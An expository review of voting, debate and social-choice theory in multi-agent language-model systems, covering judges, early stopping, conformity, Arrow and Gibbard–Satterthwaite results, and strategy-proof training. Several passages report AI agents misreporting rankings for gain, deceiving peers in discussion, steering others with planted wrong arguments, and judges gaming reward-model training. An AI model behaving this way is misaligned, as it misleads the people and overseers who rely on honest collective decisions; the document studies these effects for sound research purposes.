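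A rule can do better if it uses information about the answers themselves. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a judge model ranked eight candidate answers to each question. Its top-ranked answer was right 69.0% of the time, 5.2 percentage points more than majority voting on the same candidates. The gain came from questions where the right answer was in the minority. Where the right answer had a majority, majority voting did better more often than the judge (on 17.6% of questions, against 8.7%). This method improves accuracy but gives up collective choice, because the panel only proposes answers and the judge chooses among them.

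### Stopping the vote early

Running nine models is expensive, and the last few votes often can't change the result. Liu and colleagues first call five of their nine agents, starting with those that have most often agreed with the final result on similar questions. They stop once the leading answer has more votes than the runner-up could reach with all the remaining votes. After six votes, for example, they can stop if the count is 5 to 1, because three more votes would take the runner-up only to 4, but not if it is 4 to 2, because the runner-up could still reach 5.

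The method matched the average accuracy of the full vote while using an average of 5.84 agents per question and 44% fewer tokens. Five votes were enough to settle 90% of questions on a grade-school mathematics test, but only a third of those on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) derives a similar exact test.

Exact stopping keeps all of plurality's properties, including its anonymity and its failure to satisfy independence, because the order of voting affects only how many votes are needed before stopping. In one analysis, however, Liu and colleagues report seven GPQA questions out of 198 on which early stopping gave a wrong answer that the full vote would have corrected. The rule as stated can't produce such cases from the same votes, so the figures presumably come from different votes or another version of the rule.

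Other methods save more calls but risk returning a different answer from the full vote. *BARS* (2026) describes one that stops as soon as the last few answers match. If it stops after two matching answers and the nine agents would vote a, a and then b seven times, it returns a, although b would have won 7 to 2. When the voters are different models, this violates anonymity, because an agent's influence depends on when it votes. The method that *BARS* proposes can also refuse to answer, so it doesn't meet the requirement that the rule always produce a result.

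### Elected leaders and dictators

A panel can also vote on who should lead. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentElect, a simulation in which agents harvest a shared resource that regrows unless they take too much. In the basic version, four of the eight agents are candidates with assigned personas ranging from altruistic to competitive. Each round, the candidates propose agendas and the other four agents elect one candidate by plurality. The winner's agenda is added to every agent's prompt, but each agent still decides privately how much to take.

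Across all the simulations, groups with elected leaders harvested 55% more in total than groups without leaders, and the resource lasted more than twice as long. Part of the difference may be because many groups with elections included altruistic candidates, who took little for themselves. Elected leaders also beat fixed leaders by 17% on average, but that average includes fixed leaders with competitive personas, who soon exhausted the resource. With GPT-4o agents told to be truthful, the total harvest was 221 under a fixed leader who cared about the group and 179 under elected leaders. The distribution was also more equal under the fixed leader (0.97 against 0.79 on an index where 1 is perfect equality). In this simulation, elections seem to help mainly by letting a group replace a bad leader.

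An elected leader isn't a dictator in Arrow's sense, because a dictator must prevail in every preference profile, and different votes would have produced a different leader. In AgentElect, the leader doesn't decide for the group, since the agenda isn't binding. If the agenda were binding, one agent would settle every matter until the next election. The unanimity condition would still hold as long as the leader followed its own ranking, because a unanimous group includes its leader.

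Non-dictatorship doesn't protect majorities from being overruled. Suppose candidate X supports three proposals and candidate Y opposes all three. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each agree with X on two proposals, a different pair for each voter, while voters 4 and 5 agree with Y on all three. If each voter chooses the candidate they agree with more often, X wins by 3 to 2 and adopts all three proposals, although three of the five voters oppose each one. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox.

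## Agents that argue before deciding: debates and a hospital triage experiment

Agents that argue before voting can change their rankings, whereas a panel that votes without discussion submits its initial ones. Arrow's theorem takes the submitted rankings as given and covers only how they are combined, not how discussion changes them.

A Condorcet cycle can be broken when one agent changes its preference between two options. The three agents with the draft replies ranked them a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Suppose a is the shortest draft, b is medium-length, and c is the longest. Discussion persuades agent 3, which likes long drafts, to prefer b to a as well. Its ranking becomes c, b, a, and b now beats each of the other drafts by two votes to one.

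Arrow's theorem still applies to the discussion and vote taken together if the outcome depends only on the agents' initial rankings. If the discussion always removes cycles, never overturns a unanimous preference and never makes one agent a dictator, it must violate independence, so the agents' initial views of c will sometimes affect the group's choice between a and b. That can be reasonable. In the example, agent 3 changed its mind about a and b because of what it liked about c. List (2007), in *Group deliberation and the transformation of judgments*, proved a related result: a discussion can meet certain plausible conditions, including one much like independence, only if nobody changes their mind.

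If the outcome also depends on chance, or on how well each agent argues, the procedure isn't a function of the rankings alone, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Two agents and eight patients

Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, had two language-model agents negotiate over a hospital's resources. In a typical case, eight patients needed different combinations of 3 intensive-care beds, 2 ventilators, 60 units of one drug, 50 of another, 80 nursing hours and 3 surgical slots. In each of three rounds, each agent proposed a complete allocation, justified it and responded to the other's proposal.

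Agent A had an ethical framework. The software searched a philosophical text for the five passages most relevant to the debate and added them to Agent A's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The texts included works by John Stuart Mill for utilitarianism and John Rawls for the view that the worst-off come first. The other agent was either neutral or biased, with the biased agent instructed to favour white, young, male and wealthy patients regardless of medical need. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and ran 600 debates, one for each combination of 50 groups of patients, six frameworks and two kinds of opponent.

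Five of the six metrics are based on a patient's satisfaction score, which is the share of the kinds of resources the patient needs that the allocation provides in any amount. Receiving one nursing hour therefore raises the score as much as receiving twenty.

| Framework | Metric |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of satisfaction scores, each multiplied by the patient's chance of survival |
| Rawlsian | Lowest satisfaction score of any patient |
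| Egalitarian | Gini index of nursing hours (lower is better) |
| Libertarian | Variance of satisfaction scores (lower is better) |
| Prioritarian | As for utilitarian, with more weight on patients of low social and economic status |
| Care ethics | Sum of satisfaction scores, with more weight on vulnerable patients |

The libertarian metric is an odd choice, since libertarians such as Robert Nozick, whose book agent A consulted, don't regard equality as a goal. The results table also leaves out the debates in which agent A was libertarian. These are agent A's average scores against the neutral agent under the other five frameworks:

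| Agent A's framework | Utilitarian metric | Gini index | Lowest satisfaction score | Care metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.17 | 0.268 | 0.504 | 0.905 |
| Egalitarian | 5.11 | 0.264 | 0.673 | 0.946 |
| Rawlsian | 4.94 | 0.302 | 0.668 | 0.782 |
| Prioritarian | 5.54 | 0.227 | 0.743 | 0.742 |
| Care ethics | 5.40 | 0.131 | 0.703 | 0.934 |

On each of these four metrics, an agent with a different framework beat the agent whose framework the metric represents. Chaki and colleagues suspect that the models lean towards prioritarianism regardless of the text they are given.

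The biased agent remained much less fair than its opponent. When agent A was Rawlsian, the lowest satisfaction score averaged 0.061 in the biased agent's final allocations and 0.593 in agent A's. Agent A's average was also lower than the 0.668 it reached against the neutral agent. Chaki and colleagues conclude that the aligned agent moderates the biased one, and that the joint result can be fairer than what either agent would have managed alone. The published scores can't confirm this, because they cover only final allocations, not what either agent proposed before the debate, and they rate each agent's allocation separately.

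Some of the scores are also hard to reconcile with the definitions. When the biased agent faced a prioritarian, its lowest satisfaction score averaged 0.503, but its care metric averaged only 0.167. The care metric is a weighted sum, so it can't be smaller than the lowest score times the total weight. That total must be close to 1 or higher, because other runs reached 0.946.

In the one debate the paper reproduces in full, the discussion made the outcome worse. The agents quickly agreed on who should get the beds, the ventilator and the operations. They then kept adding doses of one drug for more patients without taking any away, and finished with plans for 50 and 53 units when the hospital had 45. Agent A's lowest satisfaction score fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.25 in the last.

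### Does Arrow's theorem explain the results?

Chaki and colleagues describe the agents' failure to agree on a fair outcome as a structural consequence of Arrow's theorem. But the theorem is about rules for combining individual preferences, and this experiment has no such rule. The agents submit two different allocations, and the scored procedure doesn't combine them into one. The experiment is large enough for the theorem, which requires at least two agents and three options, since it has two agents and far more than three possible allocations.

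A single debate also could not reveal a violation of independence or non-dictatorship, the two conditions that cause the trouble. Independence concerns the results of two different profiles, and a dictator is an agent that prevails in every profile. Testing either condition would require rerunning the negotiation with altered preferences. For independence, the test could change only how the agents regard a third allocation and check whether their choice between the first two changes.

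Arrow's theorem also assumes that a rule uses only rankings, but this experiment provides numerical scores. All the patients' satisfaction scores are on the same scale, so a hospital could rank every allocation by a fixed weighted sum of the six metrics. An allocation that is better than another on all six metrics would also rank higher overall, and the ranking of any two allocations wouldn't depend on a third. Choosing the weights would be a contentious ethical decision, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. The hospital could also average the two agents' proposals for drugs and nursing hours, which are divisible, and the average would stay within the supplies if both proposals did. Beds and ventilators can't be split this way, but the agents agreed on those in the reproduced debate.

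The paper does prove that the frameworks can conflict. In its example, six people share a cake. Alex enjoys each slice more than the last, while Eli cares only about getting some. Maximising total enjoyment means giving Alex the whole cake, but helping the worst-off means giving Eli a slice, so no division is best by both standards. A single person who cared about both standards would face the same dilemma, so the conflict doesn't come from combining different agents' preferences.

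Some of the results have causes other than this conflict. On average, the prioritarian agent's allocations scored better than the utilitarian agent's on the utilitarian metric, and they also had a lower Gini index, a lower variance and a higher minimum score. The utilitarian agent could therefore have done better by its own standard and the other three, but it didn't find the better allocations. The biased agent discriminated because it was prompted to.

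Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, makes a similar unjustified inference from Arrow's theorem, concluding that there is no optimal way for debating agents to decide. If a question has a right answer, the best procedure is the one that finds it most often, and the theorem has no bearing on which procedure does so.

### Consensus or a vote

According to Tillmann, most debate systems end with a majority vote, a judge or a consensus. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of ending a debate between three copies of Llama 3 8B with different expert personas. In the three consensus protocols, the agents revised a shared answer until more than 50%, more than 66% or all of them accepted it. In the four voting protocols, they discussed the question for three rounds and then chose among several answers by simple,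 ranked, approval or cumulative voting. In cumulative voting, each agent divides 25 points among the answers.

| Test | One agent reasoning step by step | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
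| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

The voting averages leave out approval voting, which failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the agreeable agents often approved every answer.

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus suits knowledge tasks, where it beats voting by an average of 2.8 points, and that voting suits reasoning tasks, where it beats consensus by 13.2. The 13.2-point lead comes almost entirely from two tests, since the methods tied on StrategyQA. Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. With three agents, "more than 50%" and "more than 66%" both mean at least two agents, so those two protocols should perform identically, but their StrategyQA scores differed by 3.5 points.

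Groups that voted also talked for longer, averaging 3.38 rounds against 1.42 for groups that sought consensus, so the comparison doesn't isolate the decision rule. Longer discussion probably didn't cause voting's lead, because in a separate test on StrategyQA, more rounds before the vote slightly reduced accuracy. Adding agents slightly raised accuracy, as did having each agent draft an answer before seeing the others'. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) reports the same split between knowledge and reasoning, and finds that a judge does well on the same kinds of task as voting. That thesis, posted in 2026, describes the same research programme, so it is not independent confirmation.

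In legal reasoning, the better method depended on the model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, asked three agents whether a statement followed from articles of Japanese law. The table gives average accuracy over three years of test questions, 264 in all. The first column shows the accuracy of the majority answer among three samples from a single model.

| Model | No debate | Debate, then consensus | Debate, then ranked vote |
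|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Consensus did better than voting with the two larger models, and worse with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues think that strong models correct each other's mistakes when they have to agree, while weak ones adopt the first argument they see. Four models are too few to establish a threshold, and the gaps of two to four points amount to five to eleven questions. One of the "larger" models, Qwen3 30B-A3B, also uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. As in the earlier study, results improved with more agents but got worse with more rounds.

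These results don't support a general rule for choosing between consensus and voting. An 8B model did better with consensus on general knowledge and with voting on law. Arrow's theorem doesn't provide a rule either, since votes on a yes-or-no legal question can't form a cycle.

### Whether the debate adds anything

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found that voting accounts for most of the benefit usually credited to debate. Across seven tests, five agents using Qwen2.5 7B averaged 76.9% accuracy when they voted without discussion and 73.8% with the best form of debate, while a single agent averaged 72.1%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%.

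They explain this with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts. An agent with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. When it hears a peer's answer, it adds one count for that answer. If the peer has the same belief, there is a 60% chance that the agent's belief in the right answer rises to 4/6 and a 40% chance that it falls to 3/6. Weighted by those chances, the average is still 60%. The belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, so debate in this model changes beliefs without making them more accurate on average.

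The model assumes that agents count answers and ignore how good the arguments are. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a theory in which agents infer the concept behind a question from each other's responses. Under that theory, debate can beat a majority vote.

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of peers from the effect of thinking again. They took questions on which five GPT-4o agents disagreed and asked each agent to reconsider with and without seeing the others' answers. When the agents reconsidered alone, 37% of the answers changed. Among the agents whose answers had stayed the same, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer after seeing the others' answers. Of those 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and the rest exchanged one wrong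 answer for another. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 76.2% of the time at first. Accuracy rose to 77.35% both after the agents reconsidered alone and after they read each other's full reasoning, though the second method used 57% more tokens.

### Giving way to the majority

Agents are influenced by how many peers support an answer as well as by the peers' arguments. In a test by Hao and colleagues with four peers, an agent was right 14.0% of the time when one peer gave the right answer, 61.2% when two did and 89.2% when three did. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied an agent that reads five peers' opinions and then decides alone. They instructed some of the peers to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such peers, but their accuracy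 fell sharply when there were three. With all five arguing for a wrong answer, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. Wrong arguments also lowered accuracy more when they were longer or came from a more capable model.

Conformity weakens the case for counting votes. If one of three voters is right 70% of the time and the other two copy it, every vote is unanimous, but the panel is no more accurate than the first voter alone. A large majority after a debate may therefore reflect little more than one agent's opinion.

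Conformity also affects anonymity. A vote can treat all the final ballots equally even if the full procedure, including the debate, doesn't treat the initial rankings equally. If a large model persuades others more easily than a small one, the outcome depends on which of them started with a given view. That extra influence may be useful when the aim is to find a correct answer, but when the agents stand for different people, it gives more power to whoever has the more persuasive model.

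Hiding the agents' names solves part of the problem. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) took cases where an agent and one peer disagreed, and subtracted the share in which the agent kept its own answer from the share in which it adopted the peer's. For Qwen2.5 32B on MMLU, the difference was 0.608, a strong tendency to defer. It fell to 0.024 when the prompt no longer revealed which answer was the agent's own. But hiding names doesn't equalise the length or quality of the arguments, so a persuasive agent keeps its advantage.

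Newer models seem to change their answers less often on questions of opinion. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 political and social questions. Instructions to be friendly or hostile strongly affected how much agreement the models expressed, but in every set-up at least 92% of their final choices matched their initial ones. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) likewise found that discussion seldom changed simulated group members' preferences, so the outcome depended on whether the group used majority choice, the median or unanimity. If debate doesn't change agents' preferences, the problem of aggregating them remains.

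Agents assigned different roles may stop favouring their own role's concerns after a discussion. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, gave three copies of the small model Qwen3.5 4B the roles of intake, provider and scheduler at a clinic. The agents rated the importance of patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and overtime. In all 12 combinations of role and clinic conditions tested, the agent at first gave its own role's concern more weight than the other agents did. After three rounds of exchanging scores, this difference clearly remained in only three combinations and was clearly reversed in six. When the agents exchanged arguments as well, it clearly remained in one and was reversed in three. Simply moving each agent's scores part of the way towards the average preserved all 12 differences. The discussion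 also did not reliably bring agreement. When the clinic faced heavy overtime, the agents' weights were about twice as far apart afterwards as before.

### Whether discussion makes rankings easier to combine

Discussion can prevent majority cycles without producing agreement if it leads people to see the options along the same line, such as from short to long or from left to right. A voter's ranking is single-peaked if options rank lower the farther they are from the voter's favourite in either direction along that line. When an odd number of voters all have single-peaked rankings along the same line, majority cycles cannot occur.

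The best evidence for this comes from people. *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy*, by List, Luskin and colleagues, compared participants' rankings before and after Deliberative Polls, events at which citizens discuss an issue at length. The rankings moved closer to single-peakedness, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Growing agreement did not fully explain the change.

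Simulations give a more mixed picture. In *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007), simulated agents adopted the majority view of others with similar rankings before a vote. Cycles became rarer only when each agent listened to a fairly wide range of others, and the group then lost much of its variety of rankings. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021), Rafiee Rad and Roy found that discussion tended to bring rankings closer to a looser form of single-peakedness, in which the peak may be a plateau of equally good options. But when participants strongly favoured their own opinions, discussion tended to create cycles. The stubborn models in Qian's debates may be closer to that case.

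There is little direct evidence either way for language models, because the debate experiments mostly record each agent's chosen answer, and first choices alone can't reveal a cycle. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that in some model families, opinions move outside the range in which the group began. This can't happen in simple theories of discussion, which treat a revised opinion as an average of earlier ones. A group could therefore start out unanimously preferring x to y and end up choosing y. That would be a success if a good argument changed every agent's mind, but if the models were drifting towards a shared bias, it would be a failure of unanimity that wouldn't be visible in the final ballots.

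Persuading other agents before a vote can leave the persuader with a worse result. Adachi, Chung and Kurihara (2023), in *(The Impossibility of) Deliberation-Consistent Social Choice*, proposed that voting rules should prevent this. They proved that no voting rule can do so while also respecting unanimous preferences and treating all voters equally. Under plurality voting, for example, suppose that five of ten agents vote for b, four for c and one for a, and that the agent voting for a ranks the options a, b, c. If this agent persuades two of b's supporters to adopt its ranking, its least favourite option, c, wins with four votes to three each for a and b. Had the agent said nothing, b would have won.

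## Agents that misreport their rankings

An agent may change the result by casting a false ballot. In the first section's profile, three agents rank the options a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a, so b wins under the Borda rule with 7 points, ahead of a with 6 and c with 2. Suppose agent 1, whose favourite is a, reports a, c, b instead. Its ballot now gives one point to c instead of b, so a and b tie on 6, c has 3, and a wins if ties go to a. If the program breaks ties at random, agent 1 still gains, because a now has an even chance of winning instead of none.

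The other agents can misreport too. If agents 1 to 3 all put b last, a leads with 6 points to 5 for c and 4 for b. Agents 4 and 5 can't make b win, but by reporting c, b, a they can keep a, which they like least, from winning. Then c wins with 7 points even though all five agents prefer b to c, because the Borda rule guarantees unanimity only for the rankings that agents report.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

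A rule is strategy-proof if no agent can ever get an outcome it prefers by reporting a false ranking. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that very few rules are strategy-proof. Their result covers rules that accept every possible combination of rankings, always pick exactly one winner without using chance, and have at least three options that can win. Such a rule is strategy-proof only if it always picks one particular agent's favourite among the options that can win.

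The original proofs use Arrow's theorem. One can build a collective ranking from a strategy-proof rule by moving two options, x and y, to the top of every ballot, keeping each agent's order of the two, and checking which wins. Suppose one agent reorders the options below x and y, and this changes the winner from x to y. If the agent prefers y, it would gain by submitting the second ballot when the first is true, and if it prefers x, it would gain by doing the reverse. Strategy-proofness rules out both cases, so the comparison of x and y depends only on how agents rank those two, which is Arrow's independence condition. The collective ranking also satisfies Arrow's other conditions except non-dictatorship, so it must have a dictator, and that agent also dictates the original rule.

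Majority voting is strategy-proof when there are only two options. Picking the median agent's favourite is also strategy-proof when all the rankings are single-peaked along the same line. An agent whose favourite is to the left of the median changes nothing by claiming one further left, and if it claims one to the right of the median, it can only move the result away from its true favourite.

### Rules that use chance

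The theorem doesn't cover rules that choose the winner by lottery. Such a rule is strategy-proof if no misreport can raise an agent's expected utility, for any utilities consistent with its ranking. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) showed that all strategy-proof rules of this kind are random mixtures of unilateral rules, in which only one agent can affect the outcome, and duple rules, in which only two fixed options can win.

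One mixture of duple rules draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. For the five agents, a would win two times in three and b one time in three. But if the list included a fourth option d that every agent ranked last, c would face d one time in six and win, even though every agent prefers b to c.

Random dictatorship, a mixture of unilateral rules, draws an agent at random and chooses its favourite option. An agent's ballot matters only if that agent is drawn, and then an honest ballot gives the agent what it wants. Random dictatorships are the only strategy-proof rules that never choose an option if there is another that every agent prefers. If all agents have the same chance of being drawn, the rule also satisfies anonymity and gives each group a share of the probability equal to its share of the agents. The five agents would get option a with probability 60%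 and option b with probability 40%.

Apart from its randomness, the rule's main drawback is that it ignores everything below first place. In the first section's example, where only one of five agents ranks the Condorcet winner first, that option wins only 20% of the time. Brandt, Lederer and Romen point out in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that Gibbard's result implies no strategy-proof lottery always elects the Condorcet winner. This is why maximal lotteries can't be strategy-proof.

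Ties create a further difficulty when language models answer "no preference" on ballots that allow it. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties is both strategy-proof and efficient (meaning that no other lottery would be better for some agents and worse for none). This holds even for a much weaker form of strategy-proofness.

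### Neural networks that learn to manipulate

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that opportunities to misreport exist, but not how common they are or how easy they are to find. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to look for them. Each network cast one ballot in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates, while all the other voters were honest. It knew its own utility for each candidate and one of six kinds of information about the electorate:

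- how many first places each candidate had
- the order of the candidates by first places
- the margin in every pairwise contest
- the order of those margins by size
- only who won each pairwise contest
- only who would win if everyone voted honestly

The researchers measured each network's average gain over honest voting and compared it with that of an ideal manipulator that sees every ballot.

The Borda rule was among the easiest of the eight rules to exploit. Networks could profit from misreporting even when given only the winner of each pairwise contest, and they could be smaller than the networks needed to exploit some other rules. Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, shared some of this weakness. Instant-runoff was quite resistant when information was limited, although the ideal manipulator could exploit it.

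Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable rules overall. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is narrowest. Split Cycle ignores the narrowest victory in each majority cycle and elects whoever is then undefeated. Networks that knew only who would win under honest voting achieved 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's gain under instant-runoff voting, but lost or gained almost nothing under these two rules. When voters and candidates were points on a plane and voters preferred nearby candidates, even the best networks couldn't gain by misreporting under Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores.

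Computational difficulty was a poor safeguard against misreporting. Finding a ballot that elects a chosen candidate under Nanson's rule is NP-hard when the number of candidates is not fixed, yet neural networks learned to gain by misreporting their rankings under this rule when preferences were more random.

These electorates are about the size of an AI panel, so the results suggest avoiding the Borda rule if agents might vote strategically, and hiding ballots until all are in. But each network faced a single electorate of honest voters, and Holliday and colleagues leave open what happens when every agent manipulates.

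### Can language models find a profitable ballot?

A language model has no special training for a voting rule and must work out a false ballot from a description. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a benchmark for this ability. Each of its 600 elections has five voters, three to five options and one of five rules. The model sees its assigned ranking, the other four ballots and the order for breaking ties. A program tries every ballot the model could have cast, at most 120, and identifies those that would have produced a better result. Such a ballot exists in half of the elections. Each of four prompts gives the model a different instruction: vote honestly, get the best winner it can, remember that honest voting matters, or act as an expert in voting theory.

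The current version reports only baselines, with no results for language models. In elections where misreporting can help a voter, an honest voter never gains, a voter that picks a valid ballot at random gains 22% of the time, and exhaustive search always finds a ballot that improves the outcome for the voter. A model would therefore have to gain more than 22% of the time to show any skill. Random ballots succeed more often under instant-runoff (30%) than under the Borda rule (13%). This doesn't contradict the neural-network study, because the benchmark includes equal numbers of manipulable elections for each rule, regardless of how often they occur in practice.

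One of the benchmark's measures should be interpreted with care because it counts any departure from the true ranking as a false manipulation when the model could not gain by misreporting. Under plurality, a model that swaps its third and fourth choices would count as a manipulator, even though only first choices affect the result.

### Language models in matching markets

Results for language models do exist for a related problem, in which a central program assigns applicants to places. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash represent five job seekers, students or parents competing for five places. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, and submitted a ranking that could differ from its true one. The researchers compared five mechanisms:

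- Random serial dictatorship: applicants choose in random order from the places that remain.
- Deferred acceptance: applicants apply down their lists, and each place provisionally keeps its best applicant so far.
- Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance: the same, but the program then cancels provisional holds that blocked other applicants without helping the holder.
- Top trading cycles: applicants trade the priority they have at different places.
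- Boston: each place accepts its best applicant permanently in every round, so an applicant who fails to get a popular first choice may find the second choice already full.

The first, second and fourth mechanisms are strategy-proof for the applicants. They can be so without a dictator because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that agents may rank the outcomes in any order. Here each applicant cares only about its own place, which rules out most rankings of complete assignments.

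| Mechanism | Can a misreport pay? | Honest reports by language models | Honest reports by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Yes | 87% | about 70% |
| Top trading cycles | No | mostly 70–90% (Gemini) | 56–96% |
| Boston | Yes | clearly the lowest | – |

The figures for people come from earlier experiments. Only the two versions of deferred acceptance were meant to have closely matched instructions, and the model figures for them cover two of the five sets of preferences. The models were more honest than people under both versions, and unlike people, they were more honest under the version where honesty is always best. Theory doesn't fully explain the models' behavior, however. Gemini misreported more under top trading cycles, where it could gain nothing,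 than under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, where it sometimes could. Honesty was also about four percentage points lower in the job market than in the formally identical school and nursery markets.

Hoshino and colleagues compared agents' outcomes with what would have happened if every agent had been honest. Under the Boston mechanism, agents that misreported often got a place they liked better. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, misreporting often backfired, even when agents' preferences allowed a beneficial lie. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an agent's own lie, because other agents' lies may also have affected its outcome.

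The prompt printed for ordinary deferred acceptance also describes the efficiency-adjusted version. This may be a printing error, but if the agents read that text, the eight-point gap between the two mechanisms can't come from their rules. Some agents also named mechanisms and their best strategies without any hint in the prompt, so their honesty may partly reflect textbook knowledge and might not extend to an unfamiliar mechanism. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning mode off, so agents in stronger set-ups may find more of the false rankings that benefit them.

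Agents that report their rankings honestly may still deceive each other in the discussion before a vote. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues found deception in 28.65% of messages among GPT-5.4 agents whose goals were fully aligned, although no prompt mentioned deception or strategy. The rate was lower, at 21.65%, among agents with competing goals.

### When no agent casts a ballot

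If a developer infers agents' rankings from data, the agents don't submit ballots they could falsify, but the people who supply the data can influence the result. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons follows the Borda rule, so the opening example also applies here. If the five agents are judges who each compare every pair equally often, response b wins 70% of its comparisons and response a wins 60%. When judge 1 starts choosing c over b, b's rate falls to 60%, and a and b get the same score.

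Judge 1 could achieve more without lying. If every judge answered honestly but judge 1 answered three times as many comparisons as each of the others, a would have the higher score. Strategy-proofness does not prevent this, because it only rules out gains from false rankings by a fixed list of agents. Copying an agent has a similar effect. Under random dictatorship, the owner of one of five agents has a 20% chance of deciding, which rises to 33% if the owner enters a second copy.

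An owner can also misreport by training the agent on a ranking that differs from the owner's own. If agent 1's owner trains it to rank the options a, c, b in this way, the agent's ballot matches its learned ordering, so a check that compares the two won't detect the misreport.

A learned ordering can also be distorted unintentionally if it is based on people's past strategic choices. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) reviews evidence that people misreport more under the Boston mechanism, also called immediate acceptance, than under deferred acceptance or top trading cycles. School officials often took the high share of pupils who got their top-listed school as a sign of satisfaction, but many families had listed a school they thought they could get. A model fitted to those lists would make the same mistake. Economists now usually treat each list as a choice among lotteries over schools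 and infer which preferences would make that choice sensible. This requires assumptions about what families believed and how well they planned.

### What strategy-proof training gives up

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies judges who answer comparisons strategically to steer the trained model towards their own preferences. Each judge's true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and a strategic judge answers as if it had different weights. The researchers proved that two existing methods for learning from diverse judges are not strategy-proof. For one of them, a single strategic judge can reduce the average reward from nearly the highest possible level to almost nothing by exaggerating how much it values a feature that nobody cares about. For example, if the response it wants is the only one with a certain unusual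 phrase, it can pretend to love the phrase.

In the worst case, making the training strategy-proof greatly lowers the average reward. Any voting problem can be rewritten as a training problem of this kind, so a strategy-proof training method would also give a strategy-proof voting rule. The method must then behave like a dictatorship or choose between only two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that with k judges, such a method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average reward, however much data it has. Suppose each of ten judges has a favorite response worth 1 to that judge and 0 to the others, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone. A dictator, whether fixed or chosen at random, picks its own favorite, and the average reward is 0.1. If the judges largely agree, a dictatorship loses much less.

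Some researchers have proposed paying judges in ways that make honesty worthwhile, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. Their own method accepts a small incentive to lie:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each judge's comparisons.
2. Find the range of weights that each judge's data leave plausible.
3. Take the median judge's weight for each feature, for every combination of plausible weights.
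4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

With d features and n comparisons per judge, the most a judge can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it. The comparisons must be informative about every policy the model might adopt, because a lie could steer training towards any of them. If judges are honest, the policy's shortfall from the best average reward is at most of the order of

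$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

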